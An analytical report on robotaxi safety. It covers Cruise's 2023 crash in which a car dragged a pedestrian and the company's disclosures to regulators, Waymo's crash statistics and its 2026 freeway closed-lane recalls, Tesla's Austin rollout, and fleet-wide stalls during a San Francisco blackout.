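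The commission approved the application by three votes to one on 10 August 2023. The local news site Mission Local reports that Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against it, first wanted to know how the companies would keep their cars from interfering at emergency scenes. *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that Cruise could already offer free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, so the vote only added permission to charge for them.

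The next evening, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped along two blocks of North Beach and held up traffic in all directions. On 17 August a fire engine hit a Cruise car at a junction and injured the car's passenger. Cruise said the fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, and Mission Local (2023) reports that the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

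### Seventeen seconds on Fifth Street

After the October crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a CPUC filing but withheld large parts of Exponent's as confidential. Stanford CIS notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) and came to harsher conclusions.

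At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a light at Market Street that had just turned green. A woman began to cross the road in front of them, on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
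| −7.9 s | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead of the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
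| −0.25 s | The Cruise software sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a wheel fault and orders a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest | 0 |

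The Cruise car had tracked the woman for 30 seconds before she stepped into the road. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time the car arrived, and the car kept accelerating. At −4.8 seconds, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's route, so it didn't treat a crash in the next lane as a danger.

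The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds before throwing her into the Cruise car's lane. During that time, the software began to track her only intermittently. It finally braked for an object in the road that it had not identified. The Nissan's driver fled.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on where the impact occurred on the car. After a frontal collision of this kind, it should have made an emergency stop. After a side collision that it classified as less severe, it could make an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to get out of traffic.

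The software located the impact using its tracking data from just before the collision. By then the woman was so close that the car itself hid most of her from its lidars (laser scanners), which could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact.

Even then, the car did not need to move, because it had already stopped in the outermost lane. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car to look for another. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

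After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so Exponent rejects the explanation that the dragging happened because the software failed to recognise a person. Cruise had therefore designed a car that could drive on after hitting a possible pedestrian if it classified the collision as a side impact. Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed. It also states that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

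The woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion, causing one rear wheel to turn at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise had designed the pull-over to reach a "minimal risk condition", SAE International's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk in that state need not be minimal, and argues that a car shouldn't move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it.

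### Whether the car could have avoided her

Quinn Emanuel's report states that the crash would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. Koopman accepts this as narrowly true but thinks it excuses too much, since any robotaxi will have to cope with other people's mistakes.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit the woman even if its software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation, which Koopman emphasises. Exponent found that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the collision, when she landed in the lane, would have stopped the car in time. A somewhat later command could still have made the collision less severe. A reaction to the Nissan's impact would have come two seconds before she landed.

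Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered in that time at its initial speed. On Exponent's figures, a driver would have hit her only if they took more than about 2.3 seconds to react to the Nissan's impact, so the comparison with human drivers is closer than Exponent's conclusion suggests.

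Koopman's other objection is that the car sped up as it approached the crosswalk, gaining 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent in its lane. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken this rule. The car correctly predicted that she would clear the lane, but its higher speed left less time to respond when she came back. Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' intuitions about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

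### What Cruise told the authorities

Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. According to notes from a later internal interview, one of them saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and could hear bumps. Cruise still classed the crash as minor at first. A bystander called 911, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called.

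The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging that night, apart from videos and photographs that a contractor took at the scene. Koopman points out that the remote assistants were also contractors, so a finding about employees doesn't cover them. The firm learned of the two assistants quoted in the notes only after Cruise had laid off staff. One declined an interview and the other didn't respond.

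At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise manager posted on an internal channel that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met officials later that day. The company was then preoccupied with news reports that blamed its car and left out the Nissan.

Cruise's representatives decided to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". It showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging was visible in one of them. According to Quinn Emanuel, internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's representatives didn't mention the dragging. The California DMV (2023), however, wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. A forensic review couldn't determine which video Cruise had played, and Quinn Emanuel didn't interview the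 regulators. Under either account, Cruise should have told officials about the dragging.

Cruise was more open with the city's police, fire and transport agencies, which saw the full video and discussed the dragging. Cruise showed journalists a clip that left out the dragging.

The written reports are easier to judge. Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day and again after ten days, and neither report described the dragging. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise first described it in an updated report on 3 November. The agency had, however, received the full video within hours of its meeting with the company. Quinn Emanuel attributes the omission partly to a paralegal who worked with little oversight. Koopman points to messages quoted in Quinn Emanuel's report, in which Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director approved a draft that left out the dragging.

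The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Until the DMV's suspension order on 24 October, Cruise kept carrying passengers in cars that could respond to a collision in the same way. Chief executive Kyle Vogt justified this by calling the crash an "extremely rare event", and another was indeed unlikely in the short term. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If the fleet drove 15,000 miles a day, one such injury per five million miles would mean about a 6% chance of another in three weeks. But the potential harm was severe, Cruise already knew how its car had behaved, and it could have ordered the cars to stay put after any collision while it investigated.

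### Suspension, recall and closure

The DMV said it suspended Cruise because its cars weren't safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect returned the company to the first stage of the permit process.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 driving systems because the collision detection software could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash (NHTSA, 2023). Cruise sent an update to the cars it was still testing with supervision. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

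The penalties were small by comparison. In June 2024 the CPUC approved a $112,500 settlement. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, report regularly on its operations and meet agency officials every quarter (Insurance Journal, *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident*, 2024). In November the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators.

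On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM didn't give the crash as a reason, but because of it Cruise had lost its service in San Francisco and more than a year of expansion.

### What shadow mode, ODD limits and earlier stages could have caught

In ordinary shadow mode, engineers would have discovered the pull-over fault only if a human driver had run someone over while the software ran silently. The driver would presumably have stayed put while the software ordered the car to move, and engineers would easily have noticed the disagreement. However, such crashes are very rare, and the victim would also have to be mostly hidden from the lidars. Shadow mode might also have missed the risky approach to the crosswalk, because the Nissan's driver accelerated towards the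 woman too and a comparison with that driver would have shown agreement.

Engineers could have learned more by feeding a false report of a side impact to a copy of the software in shadow mode whenever a car stopped in ordinary traffic, then logging whether the copy commanded the car to move. A command to pull over when the car was already in the outermost lane would have revealed a map error like the one on Fifth Street, without anyone getting hurt. This test wouldn't have shown that the software could mistake a frontal impact for a side impact. To find that, Cruise would have needed to run cars into dummies on a closed track or simulate what the lidars detect at very close range.

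The crash happened inside the ODD that the DMV had approved. The original night service would have excluded it, because that service started at 10 p.m. and left out downtown San Francisco, and the crash happened downtown at 9:30 p.m. However, people also cross against the signal on quieter streets and after 10 p.m., so narrower limits would have reduced the number of pedestrians the cars met without fixing the fault. It is also hard to blame the August vote on fares, because Cruise's driverless cars could already use that street at that hour.

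The earlier stages were too short to make such a crash likely. If a pedestrian injury happens once in five million miles, a 50,000-mile test has a 1% chance of including one, and the 790,000 miles in the city's analysis had about a 15% chance. The true rate is very uncertain, because a single event in five million miles is consistent with rates from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

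Keeping the fleet small would have postponed the first such crash, but it would not in itself have helped engineers find the fault before someone was hurt. If each car had driven 80 miles a night, the original 30 cars would have needed almost six years to cover five million miles, while 300 cars would have needed seven months. Cruise might have found the fault some other way in that extra time.

A safety driver could have prevented the dragging, because an alert driver would probably have been braking hard by the time the software tried to set off again. Koopman believes a safety driver might also have slowed down before the first impact, on seeing the woman stranded in the next lane. In Koopman's view, the repeated interference with emergency crews was ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. The stalled cars didn't reveal the pull-over fault, but they showed that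 Cruise's software often handled unusual situations badly without help.

### The pace of expansion and the design of the pull-over

On the night of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney noted in *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023) that the city had asked for safety requirements and gradual expansion before the August vote. The city was right to criticize the process, because the commission had no performance standard that Cruise could fail. Even a much worse record of stalled cars might not have changed the outcome. The DMV halved the fleet in response to the record, but only after the vote.

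The crash is weaker evidence that the fleet grew too fast. It happened about six weeks after the DMV's request, and a car in a fleet of 30 would have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. The absence of a safety driver mattered far more to the woman's injuries than the number of cars or the hours of service.

The design of the pull-over explains the dragging more directly. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because stranded vehicles had drawn intense criticism. If so, the rollout gave the company misleading feedback, because officials and residents complained about blocked lanes dozens of times before one crash showed the danger of moving too soon. An operator that fixes the problems that draw the most complaints can make a rare but serious accident worse.

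Koopman recommends a brief wait for a remote assistant after any collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's longer account of the crash, argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. A remote assistant can give a wrong answer, as one later did about a school bus in Austin, but here the assistants had video of the collision within seconds. Cruise had reported five collisions in its paid driverless service in about a year, so a two-minute wait after each would have blocked lanes for only ten minutes in total, plus any waits caused by false collision alarms. The rule would have worked equally well with a fleet of 30 or 300 cars.

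The pace of expansion doesn't explain why Cruise didn't tell the DMV about the dragging either. Its representatives knew about it before they met the department and could easily have disclosed it.

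## Waymo's and Tesla's driverless expansion, and the freeway restrictions of 2026

Waymo's record on city streets is the strongest evidence that a staged rollout can work. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo added freeways as a separate step, and the results there were worse. Its cars drove into closed lanes in the spring, and did so again in the autumn after Waymo had corrected the software.

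### How Waymo adds a city

Waymo usually opens service in a city in four steps. Staff first drive the streets manually to build a detailed map. Trained specialists then sit behind the wheel while the software drives. Next, the cars carry employees, for the first time with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally they carry the public.

Waymo opened its first public driverless service near Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles, then to Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and Miami in 2026. Sources differ on whether it operated in 13 areas by November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) or 15 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

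### Crash rates over 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers. Its own crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and it counts crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. The methods come from papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 7.1 million miles and later 56.7 million.

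| Crashes per million miles, through June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The intervals in the table account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because the published percentages imply that Waymo had only three, where human drivers would have had about 58.

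The reductions extend beyond minor bumps between cars. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, against 65. At junctions they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and even a careful robotaxi has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind. The earlier paper found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles, with Waymo reporting 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

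Waymo's safety record has so far held up as its fleet has grown. An earlier version of its data covered 170.7 million miles through December 2025. The June 2026 version adds about 100 million miles and roughly 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million miles, slightly below the earlier rate of 0.71. It adds no serious crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 20. Waymo's count could still rise, because the company classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report. In Los Angeles, the reduction in airbag crashes shrank from 83% to 77%, but this involves so few crashes that the change may be due to chance.

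The rates by city are also informative about whether evidence from one place carries over to another.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate is only about 20% higher. Waymo's Phoenix rate would therefore have predicted its San Francisco rate better than the general argument for staged rollout suggests, since San Francisco's streets are much harder to drive on. The percentages also depend heavily on the benchmark, because Waymo's cars look better in San Francisco than in Phoenix mainly due to the high human rate there.

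### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose the methods and published the results, so it matters how much the results depend on its choices. In the largest adjustment, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction doesn't explain the result, because the comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't use it and show reductions at least as large.

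The benchmark also averages over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, since those people are on its roads. But beating the benchmark doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better than an alert, sober driver.

Quartz (2026) reports another objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Weighting the benchmark towards the same neighbourhoods makes the comparison fairer, but it still provides little evidence about rural roads or unmapped towns. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few to compare death rates precisely. A low average rate can also hide particular faults. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic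 Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

None of these objections comes close to offsetting an 82% reduction. It is harder to know how much the staged rollout contributed. Cruise also expanded in steps, with very different results, so the cars and how each company used what it learned must account for much of the difference. Waymo describes the crash data as a check after the fact and says it judges readiness through its safety case.

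The benchmark leaves out freeways, so even a perfect record against it would not show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers there.

### Freeways as an added condition

Freeways have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic, but traffic moves faster and stopping in a lane is dangerous. Waymo treated them as a separate condition. Its cars began carrying employees on freeways in 2024, and in November 2025 it opened freeway trips to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. By then, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, employees, journalists and other guests had been riding for more than a year, and Waymo had tested its cars for millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Customers had to opt in, and the app used freeways only when they would save substantial time. In the Bay Area, a freeway route could cut travel time in half.

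This was a careful introduction by the standards of the industry. The faults appeared about five months later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A Waymo car drives past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
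| 16 June | Waymo begins installing corrected software |
| 25 June | Freeway trips begin to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur |
| 9 November | Three cars enter coned-off lanes on Highway 101 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall for closed lanes |

### The spring incidents and the June recall

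NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first 13 incidents. On 20 April the company's Field Safety Committee, an internal body that reviews incidents, began meeting about the six that happened in Phoenix. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced "operational mitigations", which improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them.

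The Bay Area incidents a month later had a different cause. Cars already on the freeway drove between the cones into the next lane because the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. These cars hadn't missed a sign at a ramp, so better information about planned ramp closures would do little to prevent such incidents.

Elliot Slade told ABC7 that the Waymo he was riding in drove through a construction zone on Highway 101 (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*). He recalled signs, lights and cones, and said the car went through the cones and then sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, with officers shouting at it to stop. The Waymo eventually left the roadworks and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

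Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It told SFist (2026) that it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume soon. A second internal body, the Safety Board, asked for more information on 1 June and decided a week later to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway operation. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended version, dated 2 July, the new software recognised freeway roadworks better, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside them. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered roadworks. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

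In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that the April measures fit a pattern. Waymo had also kept its cars driving after early corrections for flooding and school buses, and then had more incidents. Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have stopped to investigate after the single event of 11 April, and notes that all three recalls came only after prominent news stories. Koopman also asks whether Waymo's move towards end-to-end machine learning has made faults harder to correct, but does not claim that it has.

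The criticism of the April measures is fair, since they covered the closures that had already caused trouble and the next failure came from elsewhere. It is less clear that Waymo should have stopped all freeway trips after one car passed one sign. In May, Waymo did what its critics wanted by stopping freeway trips, looking for the cause, changing the software and filing a recall. The incidents still came back, so quick fixes can't be the only problem.

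### The autumn incidents

Wilkins, quoting the November recall filing, reports at least eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

Three days after the update, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

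Press accounts differ on the date of the Highway 101 incident. Potter gives 5 November, before the update. The federal filing, as Rivers reports it, gives 9 November, which fits the other accounts placing the incident in the week before 17 November. If the later date is right, the cars failed after the corrective update.

A day after the Highway 101 incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which police hold back all lanes to slow traffic. The car tried to pass and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in roadworks, so the improvement may not have applied here.

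On 11 November the California DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made driverless freeway operation an imminent hazard to the public. The DMV also noted that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrections. It wants Waymo to show that the cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the order.

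The order applied only in California, but by 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway trips everywhere it offered them, including Miami and Austin. Two days later it recalled 4,488 cars running its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. At the end of November it still had no final remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where a person directs traffic. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished correcting the fault on 6 November.

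### Why the June correction looked good enough

The 13 spring incidents happened on only three dates. Every Waymo car that reaches a lane closure meets the same cones, so one confusing layout can produce seven incidents in a day. The number of different closures the cars have passed therefore matters much more for judging a correction than the number of miles they have driven.

A summer without incidents was weak evidence that the June software correction worked. Incidents had occurred on three dates in about six months of public service, or roughly one every two months. If the software had made no difference, nine days of full freeway service, the length of time between the first installations and the reopening, would have had about an 86% chance of passing without an incident. The period from late June to the end of September would still have had about a 20% chance.

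Engineers could have run the new software on recordings of the 13 incidents, and it might well have passed every one, but that would not show that it could handle a new layout. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need to test about 300 varied closures without an error to be 95% confident that cars enter fewer than one closure in 100. It could build many of these on a closed course or in simulation, if the simulated closures included whatever caused the cars' errors.

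The earlier stages had a similar weakness. A specialist at the wheel would probably take over before the car reached the cones, so the log would record an intervention but no incursion. The employee service had no specialist at the wheel, but its smaller fleet would encounter fewer closures.

The public numbers don't show whether the June correction helped. The two filings list 13 incidents in roughly six months before it and 11 in the four and a half months after freeways reopened, or a little over two a month in both periods. If Waymo's cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the second period, the rate per mile would have roughly halved. Measuring the effect would require the number of closures the cars encountered and how many they handled correctly. A comparable figure for human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes, would help.

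### What limiting the condition achieved

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports none in the spring incidents. But 24 incidents without a collision are too few to rule out a collision rate of about one in nine incursions, and workers on foot would be among those at risk.

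This is also why Waymo's crash data did not reveal the fault. A car that drives between cones at high speed without hitting anything adds miles to the total but no crash, so Waymo could have had the lowest crash rate in the country while the fault was active.

The staging did make the fault easier to contain. Because freeways were a separate condition, Waymo and the DMV could stop driverless freeway trips without closing the whole service. City trips continued, and Waymo said it was still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Cruise, by contrast, lost all its driverless service in California at once. Waymo's passengers could still get where they were going, only more slowly. That made it easier to act early, as Waymo did in May, although the regulator acted first in November.

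Waymo has replied that it is improving an already safe system. It described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology for more complex driving, and cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes. That reduction is well supported for city streets, but the DMV's order concerned freeways, where the published comparison doesn't apply. Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents," which is hard to reconcile with 24 incidents of the same kind in one year.

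### Tesla's first seven months in Austin

Tesla staged its robotaxi service mainly by varying where an employee sat in the car. The service began on 22 June 2025 in part of Austin, with a few cars, invited passengers and a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Tesla enlarged the area several times over the summer. When it added freeway trips in September, it moved the monitor to the driver's seat for those trips. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no permit for driverless operation, an employee sat in the driver's seat from the start. In January 2026 the company began giving some rides in Austin with no monitor in the car.

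Tesla was sensible to move the monitor behind the wheel for freeways. A monitor in the passenger seat can do little except stop the car, which is a poor response to most problems at 65 mph. But the monitors make Tesla's record hard to compare with Waymo's 271 million miles, none of which had a human driver.

Electrek counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA by mid-January 2026, over an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles. That rate isn't comparable to the human rate of one reported crash per 526,000 miles, because robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that ordinary drivers never mention to the police. Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell which crashes were minor and which involved serious errors.

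Injury crashes would be a fairer measure, but Tesla had driven too few miles for a useful comparison. In 800,000 miles of driving in Austin, human drivers would have about 2.6 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have about 0.4. One or two crashes more or fewer would change whether Tesla's record looked closer to Waymo's or to that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city by June 2026, enough that its lower injury rate there was unlikely to be luck.

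## Failures that appear only in a large fleet

A crash rate per million miles treats each car separately, so an operator can use it to predict how a larger fleet will perform only if failures in one car are unrelated to failures in the others. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, many robotaxis stopped at the same time for a shared reason. Millions of uneventful miles had provided little basis for predicting either event.

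### Shared causes and independent miles

Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops for six minutes once in every 100 hours. On average, one car is stopped at any moment. If the stops are independent, the chance that more than ten cars are stopped at a given moment is about one in 100 million. If instead a single cause stops all the cars together, the whole fleet stands still for six minutes every 100 hours. Each car's record looks the same in both cases, so counting stops per car or per mile can't distinguish them.

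Engineers call the second case a common-cause failure. The robotaxis in a fleet share software, and they may also share one cloud service and one group of remote assistants. A power cut, an earthquake or a fireworks display can cause the same problem for hundreds of cars at once, and they may then all need help from the same assistants.

Shared causes also make a long driving record weaker evidence. In February 2026 Waymo reported that its cars drove more than four million miles a week, but miles driven in a week without a blackout provide no evidence about how the fleet handles one. By the 3/n rule, an operator would need to observe about 30 blackouts without a fleet-wide stoppage to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten blackouts causes a stoppage.

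### A thousand cars asking for help

The load on remote staff is easy to calculate:

staff kept busy = number of cars · minutes per request / minutes between requests

If each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every five hours, the fleet keeps about 3 people busy. If each car needs a minute of help every ten minutes during a blackout, the company needs 100 people. A pilot fleet of 50 cars would need only 5 in the same blackout. A company might well have that many on shift anyway, so the cars would keep moving and the pilot would not reveal the staffing problem.

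The pilot copes because it has one assistant for every ten cars. The company could keep that ratio as it grew, but on ordinary days 97 of its 100 assistants would have nothing to do. If it employed 20 at a time, six times the usual need, they could answer 20 requests a minute in the blackout, so each car would get an answer only once every 50 minutes. It would drive for 9 of those minutes, get help for 1 and wait for the other 40. About 800 cars would be waiting at any moment, and half the fleet would have stopped in less than ten minutes. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 600 cars waiting.

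### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, then wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

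The timeline below combines Waymo's answers to questions from the CPUC (Waymo, 2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because some of its own buildings have lost power |
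| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with the cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the rest, which the city puts at up to 64 cases. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), from the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently by mistaking stops for cars. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of different cars that stopped, and Waymo attributes some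 of the stops to other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a one-minute check and all had happened in the six hours before the suspension, about 20 assistants could have handled the average load. The backlog therefore suggests that requests bunched together, that they took much longer than a minute, or that few assistants were free to answer. Waymo describes a concentrated spike, but its accounts don't give the number of requests or the number of assistants on duty. Its figure of about 70 assistants worldwide dates from two months later.

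The overload spread to the phone line that Waymo provides for emergency crews. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the Saturday before, but says it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

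There had been warnings. Cruise's stalled cars had blocked San Francisco streets in 2023, and during an emergency in June 2025 dispatchers called Waymo's line five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo's success in smaller outages may have been misleading for the same reason as the 50-car pilot. A check that had made each car more cautious in a small fleet led many cars to stop once the fleet was large.

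Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Suspending earlier would probably have helped, since the city's reports peaked after 5:55 p.m., when cars still had to get off the streets. But Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend service after requests surged, and in the worked example half the fleet stops in less than ten minutes. To act in time, a company has to decide beforehand what will trigger a suspension.

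### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there have more context and send fewer confirmation requests. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had increased training for emergency-line staff and created a system for prioritizing problems.

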